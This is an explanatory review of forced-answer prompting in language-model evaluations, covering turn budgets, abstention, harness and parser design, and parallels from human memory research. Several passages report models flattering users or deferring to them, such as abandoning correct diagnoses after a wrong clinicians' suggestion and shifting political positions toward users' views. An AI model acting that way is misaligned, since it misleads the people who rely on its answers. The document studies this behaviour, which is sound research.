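# Forced-answer prompting in multi-turn language-model evaluations

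## What is a forced answer, and why do evaluators demand one?

Forced-answer prompting is a way of testing large language models in which the tester at some point orders the model to commit to an answer. Until then the model may ask questions, run searches or say that it cannot tell, but after the order only a decision counts. The technique is easiest to see in tests of medical dialogue, where a model questions a patient and has to end with a diagnosis.

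In an invented example, a model plays a doctor and a second program plays a 54-year-old man with chest pain. The model asks when the pain began and whether anything eases it. The patient replies that it began this morning and that leaning forward helps a little. The model requests an ECG, but none is available. It then writes, "The evidence is insufficient to settle on a diagnosis." When the next message says, "You must name one diagnosis now," the model replies, "Pericarditis."

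Pericarditis is an inflammation of the sac around the heart, and pain that eases on leaning forward is a textbook sign of it. The transcript doesn't show whether the model's reply depended on that sign or whether the model would have produced the same word whatever the patient had said.

The harness is the program that ran this exchange. It sends the turns, offers the tools, enforces the limits and reads the answer. One limit is the turn budget, the number of turns or tool calls the harness allows before it ends the dialogue. *DiagTrace* (2026), a benchmark in which a model reconstructs the course of a clinical case request by request, also uses the term "turn budget". The message demanding one diagnosis is a forced-answer directive, which tells the model to decide now and gives it no option to decline or gather more information. If the model had named pericarditis before that message arrived,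 the diagnosis would have been a voluntary answer.

A model can also fail to answer for different reasons. The request for a heart tracing was a deferral, since the model put off its answer to learn more. "The evidence is insufficient" is an abstention if the dialogue ends there. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of diagnosis over several turns, draws the same line between holding off to ask another question and giving no answer once all the evidence is in. If the model had written that it does not give medical advice, that would have been a safety refusal, which depends on the kind of request, not on the evidence. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates such refusals from abstention. It also excludes questions that have no answer, so every question in its tests has a checkable answer that the model may not know. An empty or cut-off reply is a missing answer and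 is not evidence that the model was in doubt.

Scores tend to obscure these distinctions. For their main accuracy figure, Fang and colleagues mark a reply wrong if it explicitly abstains or if their scoring cannot match it to a listed diagnosis, though they also report abstentions separately.

*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) is a real evaluation that closely resembles the invented dialogue. It simulates patient encounters based on 1,000 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. At each turn it can question the patient, request an examination or test, or commit to a final diagnosis, but it cannot abstain. If it has not committed after 50 turns, the harness forces it to name a diagnosis based on the information it has gathered. A grading model then marks the diagnosis as correct,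 partial or incorrect.

### Offering, omitting and forbidding abstention

How often a model abstains depends a good deal on whether the prompt offers abstention, leaves it unmentioned or forbids it. Readers of benchmark papers easily confuse these three kinds of prompt.

Fang and colleagues use one prompt that doesn't mention abstention and one that offers it. The plain prompt asks for a final diagnosis and prescribes a last line containing a single disease name. The alternative adds that the model "may abstain instead" if the information is "genuinely insufficient", warns it not to do so "merely because the case is difficult", and supplies set wording for abstaining. As Fang and colleagues point out, the plain prompt is not an order to answer, because nothing in it forbids abstention. Its prescribed last line does push the model towards answering, since it has room only for a disease name.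 A forced-answer directive goes further and explicitly forbids abstention.

Prompts that offer abstention also differ in when they allow it. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions that may have no correct option, compares "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN" with "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN". Only the first wording permits a model to abstain because it can't decide between two plausible options.

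Telling a model that it may say "I don't know" can greatly change how many questions it answers. Zong and colleagues tested three models on PopQA, a set of more than 14,000 factual questions, many of them obscure. In one condition, the models were told only to answer. In another, the prompt told them to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. Coverage, the share of questions a model answers voluntarily, was as follows.

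| Model | Coverage, abstention not mentioned | Wrong among those answered | Coverage, abstention offered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 53.3% | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 44.4% | 70.4% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 96.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 12.1% |

When the prompt didn't mention abstention, all three models answered nearly every question, so on short factual questions, leaving out the option works almost like ordering the model to answer. Offering abstention had very uneven effects, and they aren't always this strong. When Fang and colleagues offered it on their clinical cases, their seven main models abstained between 0.2% and 11.9% of the time. The tasks and models differ, so the cautionary wording can't fully explain these low rates, but it probably contributes.

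A model that is offered the chance to abstain may also do so more because of the offer than because of the question. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out that naming an abstention reply can raise abstention by itself. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" as a third option to true/false reasoning questions, and three models chose it for 34.5% of questions on average. When they replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean", the models chose that almost as often. One model explained that it was using the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

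### Why evaluators force an answer

One reason evaluators demand an answer for every case is that a complete set of scores allows paired comparisons. Ravenda and colleagues, for example, ran each case twice, once as a dialogue and once with the full record supplied at the start, and found that every model did worse in the dialogue. If models could decline to answer in the dialogue version, the comparison would be missing some cases, presumably the hardest ones.

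Forcing answers also lets evaluators compare models on the same questions. The PopQA results show why this matters. When abstention is offered, Llama has the lowest error rate of the three models on the questions it answers, but it answers only about thirty. When abstention isn't mentioned, it does worst by a wide margin. Ranking the models on voluntary answers alone would compare one model's performance on about thirty questions with another's on ten thousand.

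Evaluators also force answers to find out whether a model can answer questions on which it would otherwise abstain. Ling and colleagues took the questions on which their models had chosen "Unknown", removed that option and asked again. The models then got about 66% right on average, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing, so they could evidently answer some of the questions they had declined. It is harder to say how many, because true and false answers were equally common in the full question sets but may not have been among the declined questions. A model that tends to answer "false" could gain if more of those answers were false.

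Some tasks also require a decision. When a medical consultation ends, the patient leaves with or without a treatment. Ravenda and colleagues set a limit of 50 turns partly because real consultations are bounded, and partly to stop models from ordering every available test. *STAGE-Med* (2026), which presents a system for interactive diagnosis, cites patients' limited tolerance for long interviews and the cost of examinations. It normally allows only 6 steps, but allows 24 for some of the systems used for comparison.

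These are good arguments for a turn budget but weaker ones for a forced-answer directive. A harness could stop the questions at turn 50 and still accept "I cannot tell" as the final reply, much as a real doctor can refer a patient onward. A harness can also get a diagnosis without demanding one. In *MeDxAgent* (2026), the doctor system lists three candidate diagnoses with confidence scores after every turn, and at the 20-turn limit the harness takes the candidate with the highest score. The case for forcing an answer has to rest on the claim that abstaining is no use in the task at hand, which is reasonable for an emergency but doubtful for a routine appointment.

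The main drawback of forcing an answer is that the record no longer shows which models were unsure. If one model names pericarditis after reporting that it cannot tell, and another names it without hesitation, a harness that stores only final diagnoses records the same result for both. The loss is worse when the harness requires an answer from the outset, because the transcript then contains no earlier abstention to check. Grading may add to the problem, since a guess never scores below an abstention under plain right-or-wrong marking.

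### Free and forced report in memory research

Psychologists encountered this trade-off decades earlier in human memory experiments, which had long differed in whether participants could skip a question. Koriat and Goldsmith (1994) called this difference "report option" and made it one of three dimensions for classifying memory tests. People may withhold an answer in free report but must answer every item in forced report. The other two dimensions are whether people produce an answer or select one, and whether the experimenter measures quantity or accuracy.

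Quantity is the share of all items that a person gets right, while accuracy is the share of reported items that are right. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, illustrate the difference with a witness who names three of the five people present at an event. Her quantity is 60% and her accuracy is 100%. If she adds a fourth name and gets it wrong, her quantity stays at 60% and her accuracy drops to 75%. Under forced report the two measures are equal, because the person must report an answer for every item.

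Their model divides reporting a memory into three steps. Retrieval produces a best candidate answer. Monitoring assesses the probability, $P_a$, that this answer is correct. Control compares $P_a$ with a response criterion, $P_{rc}$, and the person volunteers the answer only if $P_a \geq P_{rc}$. The criterion depends on the stakes, so a witness under oath will set it higher than a guest at a pub quiz. Forced report amounts to setting the criterion at zero. An experimenter can therefore measure what a person remembers separately from what they decide to say.

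In their first experiment, 71 students at the University of Haifa took a test of 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. Some wrote in their answers (recall) and others chose among five alternatives (recognition). Everyone took the test twice. The first time, they had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate how likely each answer was to be right. The second time, they could skip questions. A right answer earned one shekel, and a wrong one cost one shekel under the moderate incentive or ten under the high incentive.

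On the recall test, forced report gave 46.7% correct. When students could skip questions under the moderate incentive, accuracy rose to 76.4%, while quantity fell to 38.0%. Under the high incentive, accuracy reached 88.1%. Only about 1% of the students' answers changed between the two rounds, so accuracy rose because they withheld answers they doubted, not because they remembered more. The answers they volunteered had an average confidence of 0.89 in the forced round, compared with 0.29 for those they withheld. They followed their confidence more closely than its reliability warranted.

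A second experiment, with 30 students, shows that a forced score doesn't measure how far we can trust the answers people choose to give. Some of the questions were deceptive, meaning that they attract confident wrong answers. Asked for the capital of Australia, for example, many people say Sydney. Koriat and Goldsmith compared these with a mix of ordinary and very hard questions. When the students had to answer every question, their scores were almost the same, with 11.8% correct on the deceptive questions and 11.2% on the mix. When they could withhold answers, 63.0% of the answers they gave on the mix were correct, compared with only 21.0% on the deceptive questions.

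Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat (2014) describe the method that grew out of this work, which combines free report, forced report and confidence ratings from the same people. Research on language models has borrowed the logic. Zong and colleagues cite the 1996 paper and use a two-stage protocol, in which the model first answers or abstains and must then give a best guess wherever it abstained. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measures a model's confidence in one phase, uses it to predict whether the model will later answer or abstain, and estimates the confidence level at which the two are equally likely. That level closely resembles the students' response criterion. The students gave nearly the same answers in both rounds, but we can't assume a model will do the same when its prompt changes.

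### Judgement, guess and partial knowledge

The answer "Pericarditis" for the man with chest pain could be a judgement or a guess, and we can define both by what an evaluator can observe, rather than by what went on inside the model. We call an answer a judgement if it depends on the evidence in the dialogue and is more accurate than chance, and a guess if neither is true.

An evaluator can test whether the model's answer depends on the evidence by changing the evidence. For example, the evaluator can rerun the dialogue with a patient who says that leaning forward makes no difference, or who reports a swollen calf after a long flight, and check whether the diagnosis changes. If the model names pericarditis for every patient with chest pain, its answer was a guess, however fluent the explanation.

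A model can get one case right by luck, so showing that it beats chance takes many cases. The chance level is the accuracy of guessing without any knowledge of the case. It is 20% for five-option questions with the correct answers evenly spread across the options. Open-ended diagnosis has no standard figure like this. But a program that ignored the patient and always named the most common disease in the test set would be right some of the time, and a model has to do better than that program before its score is evidence of judgement.

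Partial knowledge lies between knowing and guessing, as the Haifa students' results illustrate. On the multiple-choice test, they volunteered answers to about half the questions. Based on the published averages, the answers they withheld were right roughly 36% of the time in the forced round, well above the 20% expected from blind choice but far below the 84% to 91% accuracy of the answers they volunteered. They could probably rule out an option or two. The 36% is an average over all the withheld answers, so it does not show which ones drew on partial knowledge and which were lucky guesses.

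The two tests can also disagree. A student who answers "Sydney" is relying on a real fact, that Sydney is Australia's most famous city, and is wrong because of it. A model may likewise follow a misleading symptom to the same wrong diagnosis every time, so that its answers depend on the evidence but are no more accurate than chance. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would mistake those answers for guesses. Changing the symptom would reveal a consistent error, which needs a different remedy than guessing does.

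A model counts as uncertain here if it abstained, hedged in words or gave a low confidence figure. A harness can record all three, so none of this requires a view on whether the model feels unsure.

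## How do evaluation programs end a dialogue and obtain a decision?

To force an answer, an evaluation program has to decide when the dialogue is over, prevent the model from searching further, tell the model what kind of answer is required, and find the answer in its reply. Evaluations differ at each step, and these differences affect which models are ever told to answer and how often their replies can be scored.

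### What ends the dialogue

In some designs, the model decides when to stop. *MEDIQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned multiple-choice medical exam questions into consultations. A patient program held the full record, while the model under test received only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. *MEDIQ* split the model's work into modules. After a first assessment of the case, one module judged at every turn whether the model had enough information to answer. If it didn't, a question-writing module asked the patient one question and the reply went into the log. If it did, a decision module picked one of the listed options.

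Li and colleagues called the readiness check "abstention". It is deferral in the terms used here, because a "no" led to another question rather than a final "I don't know".

The researchers tried several versions of the check, in which the model gave a plain yes or no, a confidence figure between 0 and 1, or a rating on a five-point scale. For the figure and the rating, they set the threshold for answering themselves, unlike in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments, where the students chose their own response criterion. The researchers describe their choice as arbitrary. A lower threshold would have drawn earlier answers from the same model at the same level of confidence.

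The readiness check made a large difference to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of the time. They never asked questions unless the prompt offered them the chance. When a single prompt told them to either ask or answer, their accuracy was 11.3% lower than when they answered from the opening information alone. Better readiness checks, with written reasoning and repeated sampling, raised accuracy by 22.3%, but it was still 10.3% lower than with the full record.

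A model that ends the dialogue itself never receives a forced-answer directive, and it may stop too soon. Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 15 models on 468 cases with a simulated patient that releases findings only on request. The models' accuracy was on average 12.75 percentage points lower than when they read the whole record. Zhan and colleagues link the drop partly to models settling on a diagnosis too early. A larger turn budget would not help in those cases, and a forced-answer directive could not have caused the errors.

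In *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of rounds instead of letting the model decide when to answer. The model solves puzzles in which it must, for example, question five murder suspects or work out a secret four-digit number. After 25 rounds, it has to give its final answer. Models are simple to compare because they all answer after the same number of rounds, but the evaluator never learns when a model would have chosen to answer.

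Most harnesses combine the two approaches and let the model decide when to stop, up to a limit. When there are several limits, it helps to check which one ended the runs, because knowing about only one can mislead. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (Li and Zhao, 2026), a model had to identify scientific papers from descriptions, with a limit of 30 rounds and a soft threshold of about 110,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). When the model chose its own search keywords, 306 of 540 runs ended normally, 36 hit the round limit and 198 hit the token threshold.

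In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) limit the user's patience as well as the number of turns. In their benchmark, Drift-Bench++, a model shops or handles customer-service requests for a simulated user whose opening message is vague, incomplete or mistaken. The default user starts with 10 units of patience. A question lowers patience by 2 units, a proposal the user rejects lowers it by 4, and a malformed message lowers it by 1. Browsing the shop doesn't lower it. The model can therefore ask five questions, or make two failed proposals and ask one question.

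If the model asks a question that would exceed its remaining budget, the harness leaves the question unanswered and orders a final submission. A proposal that would exceed the budget becomes the final one. The harness also gives the order when the budget runs out or the dialogue reaches 40 turns. Other simulated users start with between 7 and 12 units, so the order can come after three answered questions with one user and after six with another. Only agents designed to plan their use of the budget are shown how much remains. The others are told at most that questions use up patience, so they can't predict when the order will come.

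Some harnesses stop a run at a limit without first telling the model to answer. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, published the code for a harness that runs six models through the same loop of reasoning, searching and reading. It stops a run after 128 turns or 150 minutes and records it as "incomplete" if the model hasn't answered by then. A run can also end earlier, again without a final request for an answer, because the accumulated text no longer fits into the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

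### Taking away the tools

If the search tool is still available, a model told to give its final answer can search again instead. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) prevented this in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, which tested open-weight models on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 questions that require evidence from several documents in a fixed collection of about 100,000. A model could search and open pages for up to 20 rounds. The harness then asked for a final answer and offered no tools.

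A harness can also stop a model from answering. In one of Li and Zhao's conditions, when the model tried to answer or search again without looking inside any of the papers it had just found, the harness replaced that action with a search inside the highest-ranked unread paper. It forced 1,720 of the 5,198 searches inside papers this way.

The extra reading didn't help on average. The model identified 133 of 540 papers with the rule and 133 without it, while the number of runs that hit the round limit rose from 36 without the rule to 66 with it. Li and Zhao ran each condition only once, and their interval for the difference is about −4 to +4 percentage points, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. Comparing voluntary and forced answers would require the harness to save the answers it displaced, which the model would have given if left alone.

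### What the order says

Pagadala and colleagues quote the instruction used in a companion experiment, in which the models received passages directly and had no search tools. If a reply reached the length limit or had no readable answer line, the harness kept it and added, "Please stop here and give your final answer now." It also required exactly one line beginning with "Exact answer:". The model had 512 tokens for this second attempt, compared with 16,384 for the first.

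This is not quite a forced-answer directive, because the instructions at the top of the conversation told the model to answer "or state that you cannot determine it", and the later message didn't withdraw that permission. Some models used it often. When the passages were on topic but didn't contain the answer, Google's Gemma abstained in 57.8% of its replies and Nvidia's Nemotron in 0.6%. An evaluator who wants to rule out abstention has to say so in the directive itself, because "now" only specifies when to answer.

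Zhang and colleagues require the model to give its single best candidate. A model can do this honestly without believing the candidate is right, since it only has to rank the options. The evaluator should therefore read the reply as the top-ranked option, in which the model may have little confidence.

The required format also determines how likely a blind guess is to be right. In the puzzles of Zhou and colleagues, a blind guess finds the murderer one time in five but the secret number, whose digits do not repeat, only one time in 5,040. The free-text answers in BrowseComp-Plus have no such chance level. In Drift-Bench++, the final submission is an action, such as a purchase or a change to a flight booking. The benchmark's own program checks it, so no second model is needed to interpret the reply.

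An evaluation can let a model decline to answer but give no credit for doing so. The benchmark behind Li and Zhao's study allows "no answer" as a reply because 60 of its 600 questions have no matching paper. Li and Zhao left out those 60 questions, so this permitted reply always scores zero in their results.

Final submissions in Drift-Bench++ can also fail when the model isn't guessing, because the simulated users sometimes change their minds without saying so. Any change that is already due takes effect just before the harness judges the submission. If the submission then fails, the harness checks whether it would have satisfied the user's previous wish, which would mean the model had worked out what the user wanted but missed the change. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a simple instruction to ask when unsure, this was true of 72% of such failures in the retail tasks and about 8% in the simulated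 shop. These figures cover all final submissions, forced or not.

### Repairing and reading the reply

In Drift-Bench++, if the model's reply to the order to submit isn't a submission, the harness allows one repair of the reply's form but never chooses or improves the candidate. The harness intervenes more earlier in the dialogue. If it can't read a message, it shows the model the error and allows one retry. If the retry also fails, the harness usually asks the user a generic clarifying question on the model's behalf.

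Letting a model fix the format of its answer seems right, because an evaluator studying diagnosis or shopping has little interest in punctuation. But a retry is a new reply, and its content may change along with its format. Saving both versions would show how often that happens. Pagadala and colleagues let a readable second reply replace the first, and they checked whether this affected their main measure, how often a model repeats a wrong answer already in the conversation. When the passages contained the right answer and the wrong one was stated confidently, the rate was 9.1% both with and without the cases that had needed a retry.

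The program that extracts the answers can distort results more than any of the above. Pagadala and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-4B 800 prompts, half of them with a wrong hint. Their program marked 154 of 400 replies correct without the hint and none of 400 with it, so the hint appeared to have made the model answer every question wrong. In fact, every reply marked wrong contained the right answer, followed by a source label that the prompt had asked for and the program had not removed. Once they deleted the label, all 800 replies were correct.

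The reader's error looked like an effect of the hint because the model's formatting varied with the hint. The same thing could easily happen in a comparison of voluntary and forced answers. An order to reply with one bare line will probably produce tidier replies than an open conversation does, and with a strict reader, the tidier formatting would look like an improvement in accuracy. An order given deep into a long search might have the opposite effect.

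Strict readers also reject correct answers over small differences in format. In another run, six of the 12 replies that the reader marked wrong gave the right number with a word attached, such as "115 students" when the key was "115". Using a language model as the judge avoids most of these errors. When Pagadala and colleagues had two models relabel 1,770 outcomes, each model agreed with about 96% of the strict labels, and most disagreements were over replies the strict reader couldn't parse.

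Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o as their judge but still suspect that it rejected some correct answers because of their form. They compared the answers it marked wrong with the correct ones, character by character, and found that 19.9% of those from the model Kimi K2.6 were close matches. They think cleaning up the formatting would recover roughly that share. Their estimate is probably too high, because they count any similarity above 0.6 as a close match, which makes "1987" a match for "1988".

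### When the order produces no answer

A model can also return nothing after a clear order to answer, even when it has no tools left. Pagadala and colleagues saw this often when they ran Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 as search agents, each on about 25 questions that the model had previously answered wrongly from memory. Some runs gave the model no help, some put the right page at the top of the first search results, and some placed a passage in the model's instructions before the search began. The study's strict reader accepted only a line that began with "Exact answer:".

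| | Nemotron | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 203 | 199 |
| Runs without a readable answer | 118 | 50 |
| Of these, runs that had used all 20 rounds | 106 | 43 |
| Of these, empty replies | 92 | 0 |
| Of these, answer line in bold type | 23 | 4 |

More than half of Nemotron's runs, 118 in all, ended without a readable answer. In 23 of these, the model had answered, but the parser wrongly rejected the line because it began with the asterisks that mark bold type. Another 92 had no answer to parse because the reply was empty. Qwen3.5 never returned an empty reply, but 31 of its 50 unreadable runs ended in text that repeated itself.

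In 19 of the 51 runs where Nemotron had the decisive passage in its instructions from the start, it kept searching until the 20-round limit and then returned no text when the harness prompted it for a final answer. It had the evidence and could evidently use it. Given the same passages and questions but no search tool, it was right in 93 of 104 replies. In the search runs, it was right in 21 of the 26 cases where it gave a readable answer. Its score in the search runs is 81% if we count only readable answers and 41% if we count all 51 runs, and the choice depends on scoring policy. Deleting the asterisks would add only four correct answers.

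It isn't clear why the model returned no text. Pagadala and colleagues had turned off its extended reasoning for these runs and limited each reply before the last to 4,096 tokens, and it might have done better with reasoning on and a higher limit. The software serving the model may also be partly responsible. Such software often separates tool calls from visible text, so if the model tried to search again after losing its tools, the recorded reply could be blank. Checking this would require the raw output.

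Liu and colleagues found a comparable rate of missing answers, but with a different cause. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-weight model built for long searches, ended 38.0% of its runs without an answer, nearly always because its context window overflowed. Search-result snippets made up 85% of the text it accumulated. The rate for the other five models ranged from 0.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 16.5% for Kimi K2.6. Unlike Nemotron, which produced nothing when told to answer, Tongyi was not told to answer in these runs.

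Many of the runs that overflowed the context window had already retrieved a document containing the answer. Telling the model to answer while it still had room to reply might have produced correct answers in some of these runs, which is a good reason to set a token threshold well below the window size. It probably wouldn't have done so in most of them, because the questions on which Tongyi overflowed were hard. The other five models answered between 10.5% and 59.0% of those questions correctly.

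Both studies also tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the same benchmark. The model failed to answer in 1.3% of runs in the harness of Liu and colleagues, and gave no readable answer in 25% of the runs by Pagadala and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the harnesses differed in their round limits, search systems, choice of questions and ways of reading answers. Even so, the gap is wide enough that we should attribute a rate of missing answers to the model and its harness together.

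Some failures come from a mismatch between the model and the harness. Tongyi tends to send its search queries as a list, but the harness of Liu and colleagues accepts only a single piece of text, so it rejected about one in nine of Tongyi's searches before they reached the search engine. A model whose searches are rejected ends its run with less evidence than it requested. Later, when Liu and colleagues sorted wrong answers by type, their program classed 99.0% of Tongyi's as misunderstandings. They explain that this figure is an artefact, because the overflowing runs had left "No answer found." in the answer field and the program compared that text with the correct answer as if it were the model's own.

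Li and Zhao's records show how much an evaluator can learn by logging why each run ended. Their category for runs that name no paper combines explicit abstentions with runs that just stopped. When the model had to paste the whole question into every search, 238 of 540 runs fell into this category. Only 154 runs hit a limit, so at least 84 of the 238 ended normally, and many of those were probably real abstentions. With keyword searches, 234 runs hit a limit but only 73 named no paper, so at least 161 runs hit a limit and still produced an answer.

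## How far does the order reduce abstention and expressed uncertainty?

An order to answer can only remove abstentions the model would otherwise have made, and models may rarely abstain on medical cases. Fang and colleagues ran their plain prompt and the one that offers abstention on the same 1,035 cases, with the findings in the same order.

| Model | Correct, abstention not mentioned | Correct, abstention offered | Abstained when offered |
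|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75.9% | 72.9% | 5.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 64.7% | 61.4% | 11.9% |
| Med42-70B | 59.3% | 58.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.3% | 56.2% | 4.5% |
| Med42-8B | 50.5% | 46.2% | 4.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 46.5% | 44.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.8% | 45.6% | 3.3% |

As the last column shows, even an order that eliminated abstention would lower the rate by at most 12 percentage points compared with this offer, and by almost nothing for Med42-70B. A less cautiously worded offer might have led to more abstentions, leaving more for an order to remove. Fang and colleagues don't report an abstention rate for the plain prompt, which doesn't forbid abstaining, so we can't tell how many abstentions leaving out the offer prevented, or how many more a real order would have prevented.

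GPT-5 mini declined 5.3% of cases and lost 3 points of accuracy, but this doesn't establish that it knew the answer in more than half of the cases it declined. Each prompt had its own run of the conversation, and either the wording or ordinary variation between runs changed some diagnoses as well. Med42-8B lost 4.3 points while abstaining on only 4.0% of cases, so some of its loss must have another cause. Qwen3-4B was more accurate when offered the chance to abstain. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Fang and colleagues ran on only 50 cases, never abstained, yet it got 84% right with the offer and 78% without.

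Permission to abstain also did little to protect correct diagnoses from bad advice. After the first diagnosis, Fang and colleagues told the model that several experienced clinicians had settled on a particular disease, which was wrong, and asked it to reconsider, with abstention still allowed. GPT-5 mini abandoned 159 correct diagnoses, replacing 116 with a wrong one and 43 with an abstention. MedGemma-27B replaced 320 with a wrong diagnosis and 77 with an abstention, and all seven models switched to a wrong diagnosis more often than they abstained. In six of the seven, most of the new wrong diagnoses matched the clinicians' suggestion. When the same suggestion came from neighbours with no medical training, GPT-5 mini abandoned only 20 correct diagnoses.

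Disagreement among the clinicians had more effect on abstention. When three of five clinicians backed the wrong disease and two the right one, GPT-5 mini abstained on 15.4% of cases and Med42-8B on 26.3%. With the numbers reversed, the rates were 9.2% and 22.6%. The clinical findings were the same both times, so a model's abstention rate depends partly on what other people in the conversation say. Fang and colleagues therefore treat abstention as an observed outcome, not as evidence that the models judge their own uncertainty well.

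### Forced choice on questions of value

Orders to answer have a longer history in tests of political opinion, because models often decline to take sides. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Each statement has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of the 12 studies used prompts designed to make the model pick one.

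Röttger and colleagues then gave the test to ten models of the time, first with no order and then with four increasingly forceful ones. The mildest told the model to answer only with the label. The second added that it had to pick one of the four options. The third said the user would lose their job if it did not, and the fourth added that the user's grandmother would die.

Without an order, the two versions of GPT-4 never chose an option, and the two versions of GPT-3.5 chose one only once between them. Even the model that answered most often, a version of Mistral 7B, left about a quarter of the statements unanswered. When ordered to choose, GPT-3.5 did so at least 80.6% of the time, while GPT-4 still hardly ever did. Llama 2 followed the two plain orders but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned a lost job or a dying grandmother, so more forceful wording didn't reliably produce more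 answers.

The researchers also read 100 of the replies in which models failed to choose when not ordered to. In 95 of them the model said that it could not hold opinions, and in 63 it set out arguments for both sides. Only 6 were outright refusals. Few of these replies resemble the doctor model's "I cannot tell" when it had too little evidence. A model may know the arguments about taxing the rich and still decline to endorse one side, so ordering it to choose overrides a policy about opinions more than doubt about facts.

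Röttger and colleagues argue that we shouldn't draw conclusions about a model from a side it takes only when forced. Their data support this. When they rephrased the opening question in ten ways but kept the order to choose, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view".

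A much weaker order is enough to get newer open-weight models to answer. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), the prompt included the instruction "Only give one choice", and three Qwen3 models almost always answered in most languages. In English, the non-answer rate ranged from 0.3% to 1.8% across all the models tested. It was higher in Persian, so the effect of an order can depend on the language.

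Recent models still differ widely in how often they take a position when a user presses for an answer without forbidding them to decline. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations in which a scripted user reveals a political leaning, asks a question and then presses twice for a direct answer. The study counts a reply that takes no position as a refusal, even if it discusses the issue at length. On abortion, GPT-5.5 answered all users and shifted its position towards theirs, while Gemma 4 took no position with anyone. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position 35% of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with others. All six systems went along with the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Claude presumably knew the same things about abortion in every conversation, so a refusal rate that varies with the user's politics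 is a poor measure of what the model doesn't know.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) extends the criticism of forced political tests. The chat-tuned model it examines gave balanced replies to all 84 open-ended prompts. Forced-choice tests don't allow balanced answers, so the left-wing lean that many studies report may come from the format. On this account, the answers a model defaults to when forced to choose happen to match the ones these tests label progressive.

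That may be right about a model's ordinary behaviour, but some users insist on a choice, and the answer they get matters too. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) defend forcing on these grounds in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They gave 25 models more than 2,200 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In early trials without an order, most models frequently replied that both options were possible. The final prompt limited the reply to two sentences, required exactly one recommendation and forbade recommending both. The model that classified the replies then failed to identify a choice in only 4% of samples. They give no matching figure for the prompt without these rules, so it is unknown how much the rules reduced replies without a choice.

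The forced replies conveyed very little of the doubt that people have about these dilemmas. Ten human annotators also chose an action for each dilemma. Where they split evenly, 20 replies from the same model still agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. Someone who asked once would get firm advice with no hint that people disagree, and asking again would usually produce the same advice. The models didn't always recommend the cautious option. One user had five minutes to buy a trip to Iceland and hadn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the annotators preferred to wait and check, but Grok 4 recommended booking and called the open questions "minor uncertainties".

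We can't attribute the lack of expressed doubt to the order alone, because a two-sentence limit also leaves little room for hedging. A model could still obey the prompt and write, "Wait, though it is a close call." Taubenfeld and colleagues agree that a good recommendation should acknowledge the other side where appropriate, but they recorded only which action the model chose. Testing for expressed uncertainty would require coding the same replies for hedges and, ideally, varying the length limit and the order separately.

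### Pressure that raises abstention

Pressure from a user doesn't always reduce abstention. Pagadala and colleagues tested this in the experiment where models received passages directly and were allowed to say they couldn't determine the answer. The researchers inserted a wrong answer that the same model had given earlier. In one version, a previous assistant turn said "The answer is" followed by the wrong answer. In another, the user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and added, "Please confirm it."

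When the passages were on topic but lacked the answer, the confident assistant turn lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 percentage points and gpt-oss's by 6.7. The insistent user turn had almost no effect on Gemma's rate but raised gpt-oss's by 41.3 points and Qwen3.5's by 21.1. Nemotron hardly ever abstained, and its rate didn't change under either wording.

Abstention may have risen because the user asked for confirmation. A model that can't confirm a claim from the passages may say so, and the scoring counts that as an abstention. Pagadala and colleagues point this out, and also note that the insisting version changed both the speaker and the wording, so their design can't separate the effect of pressure from that of the request to confirm. A neutral order to name one answer doesn't give the model a claim to reject, and might have reduced abstention in gpt-oss.

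The increase also lowered accuracy when the passages did contain the answer. When the user insisted, gpt-oss's abstention rate rose from 0.4% to 8.3%, and its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.4%. More of its correct answers turned into abstentions than into agreement with the user, so counting only agreement would miss most of the loss.

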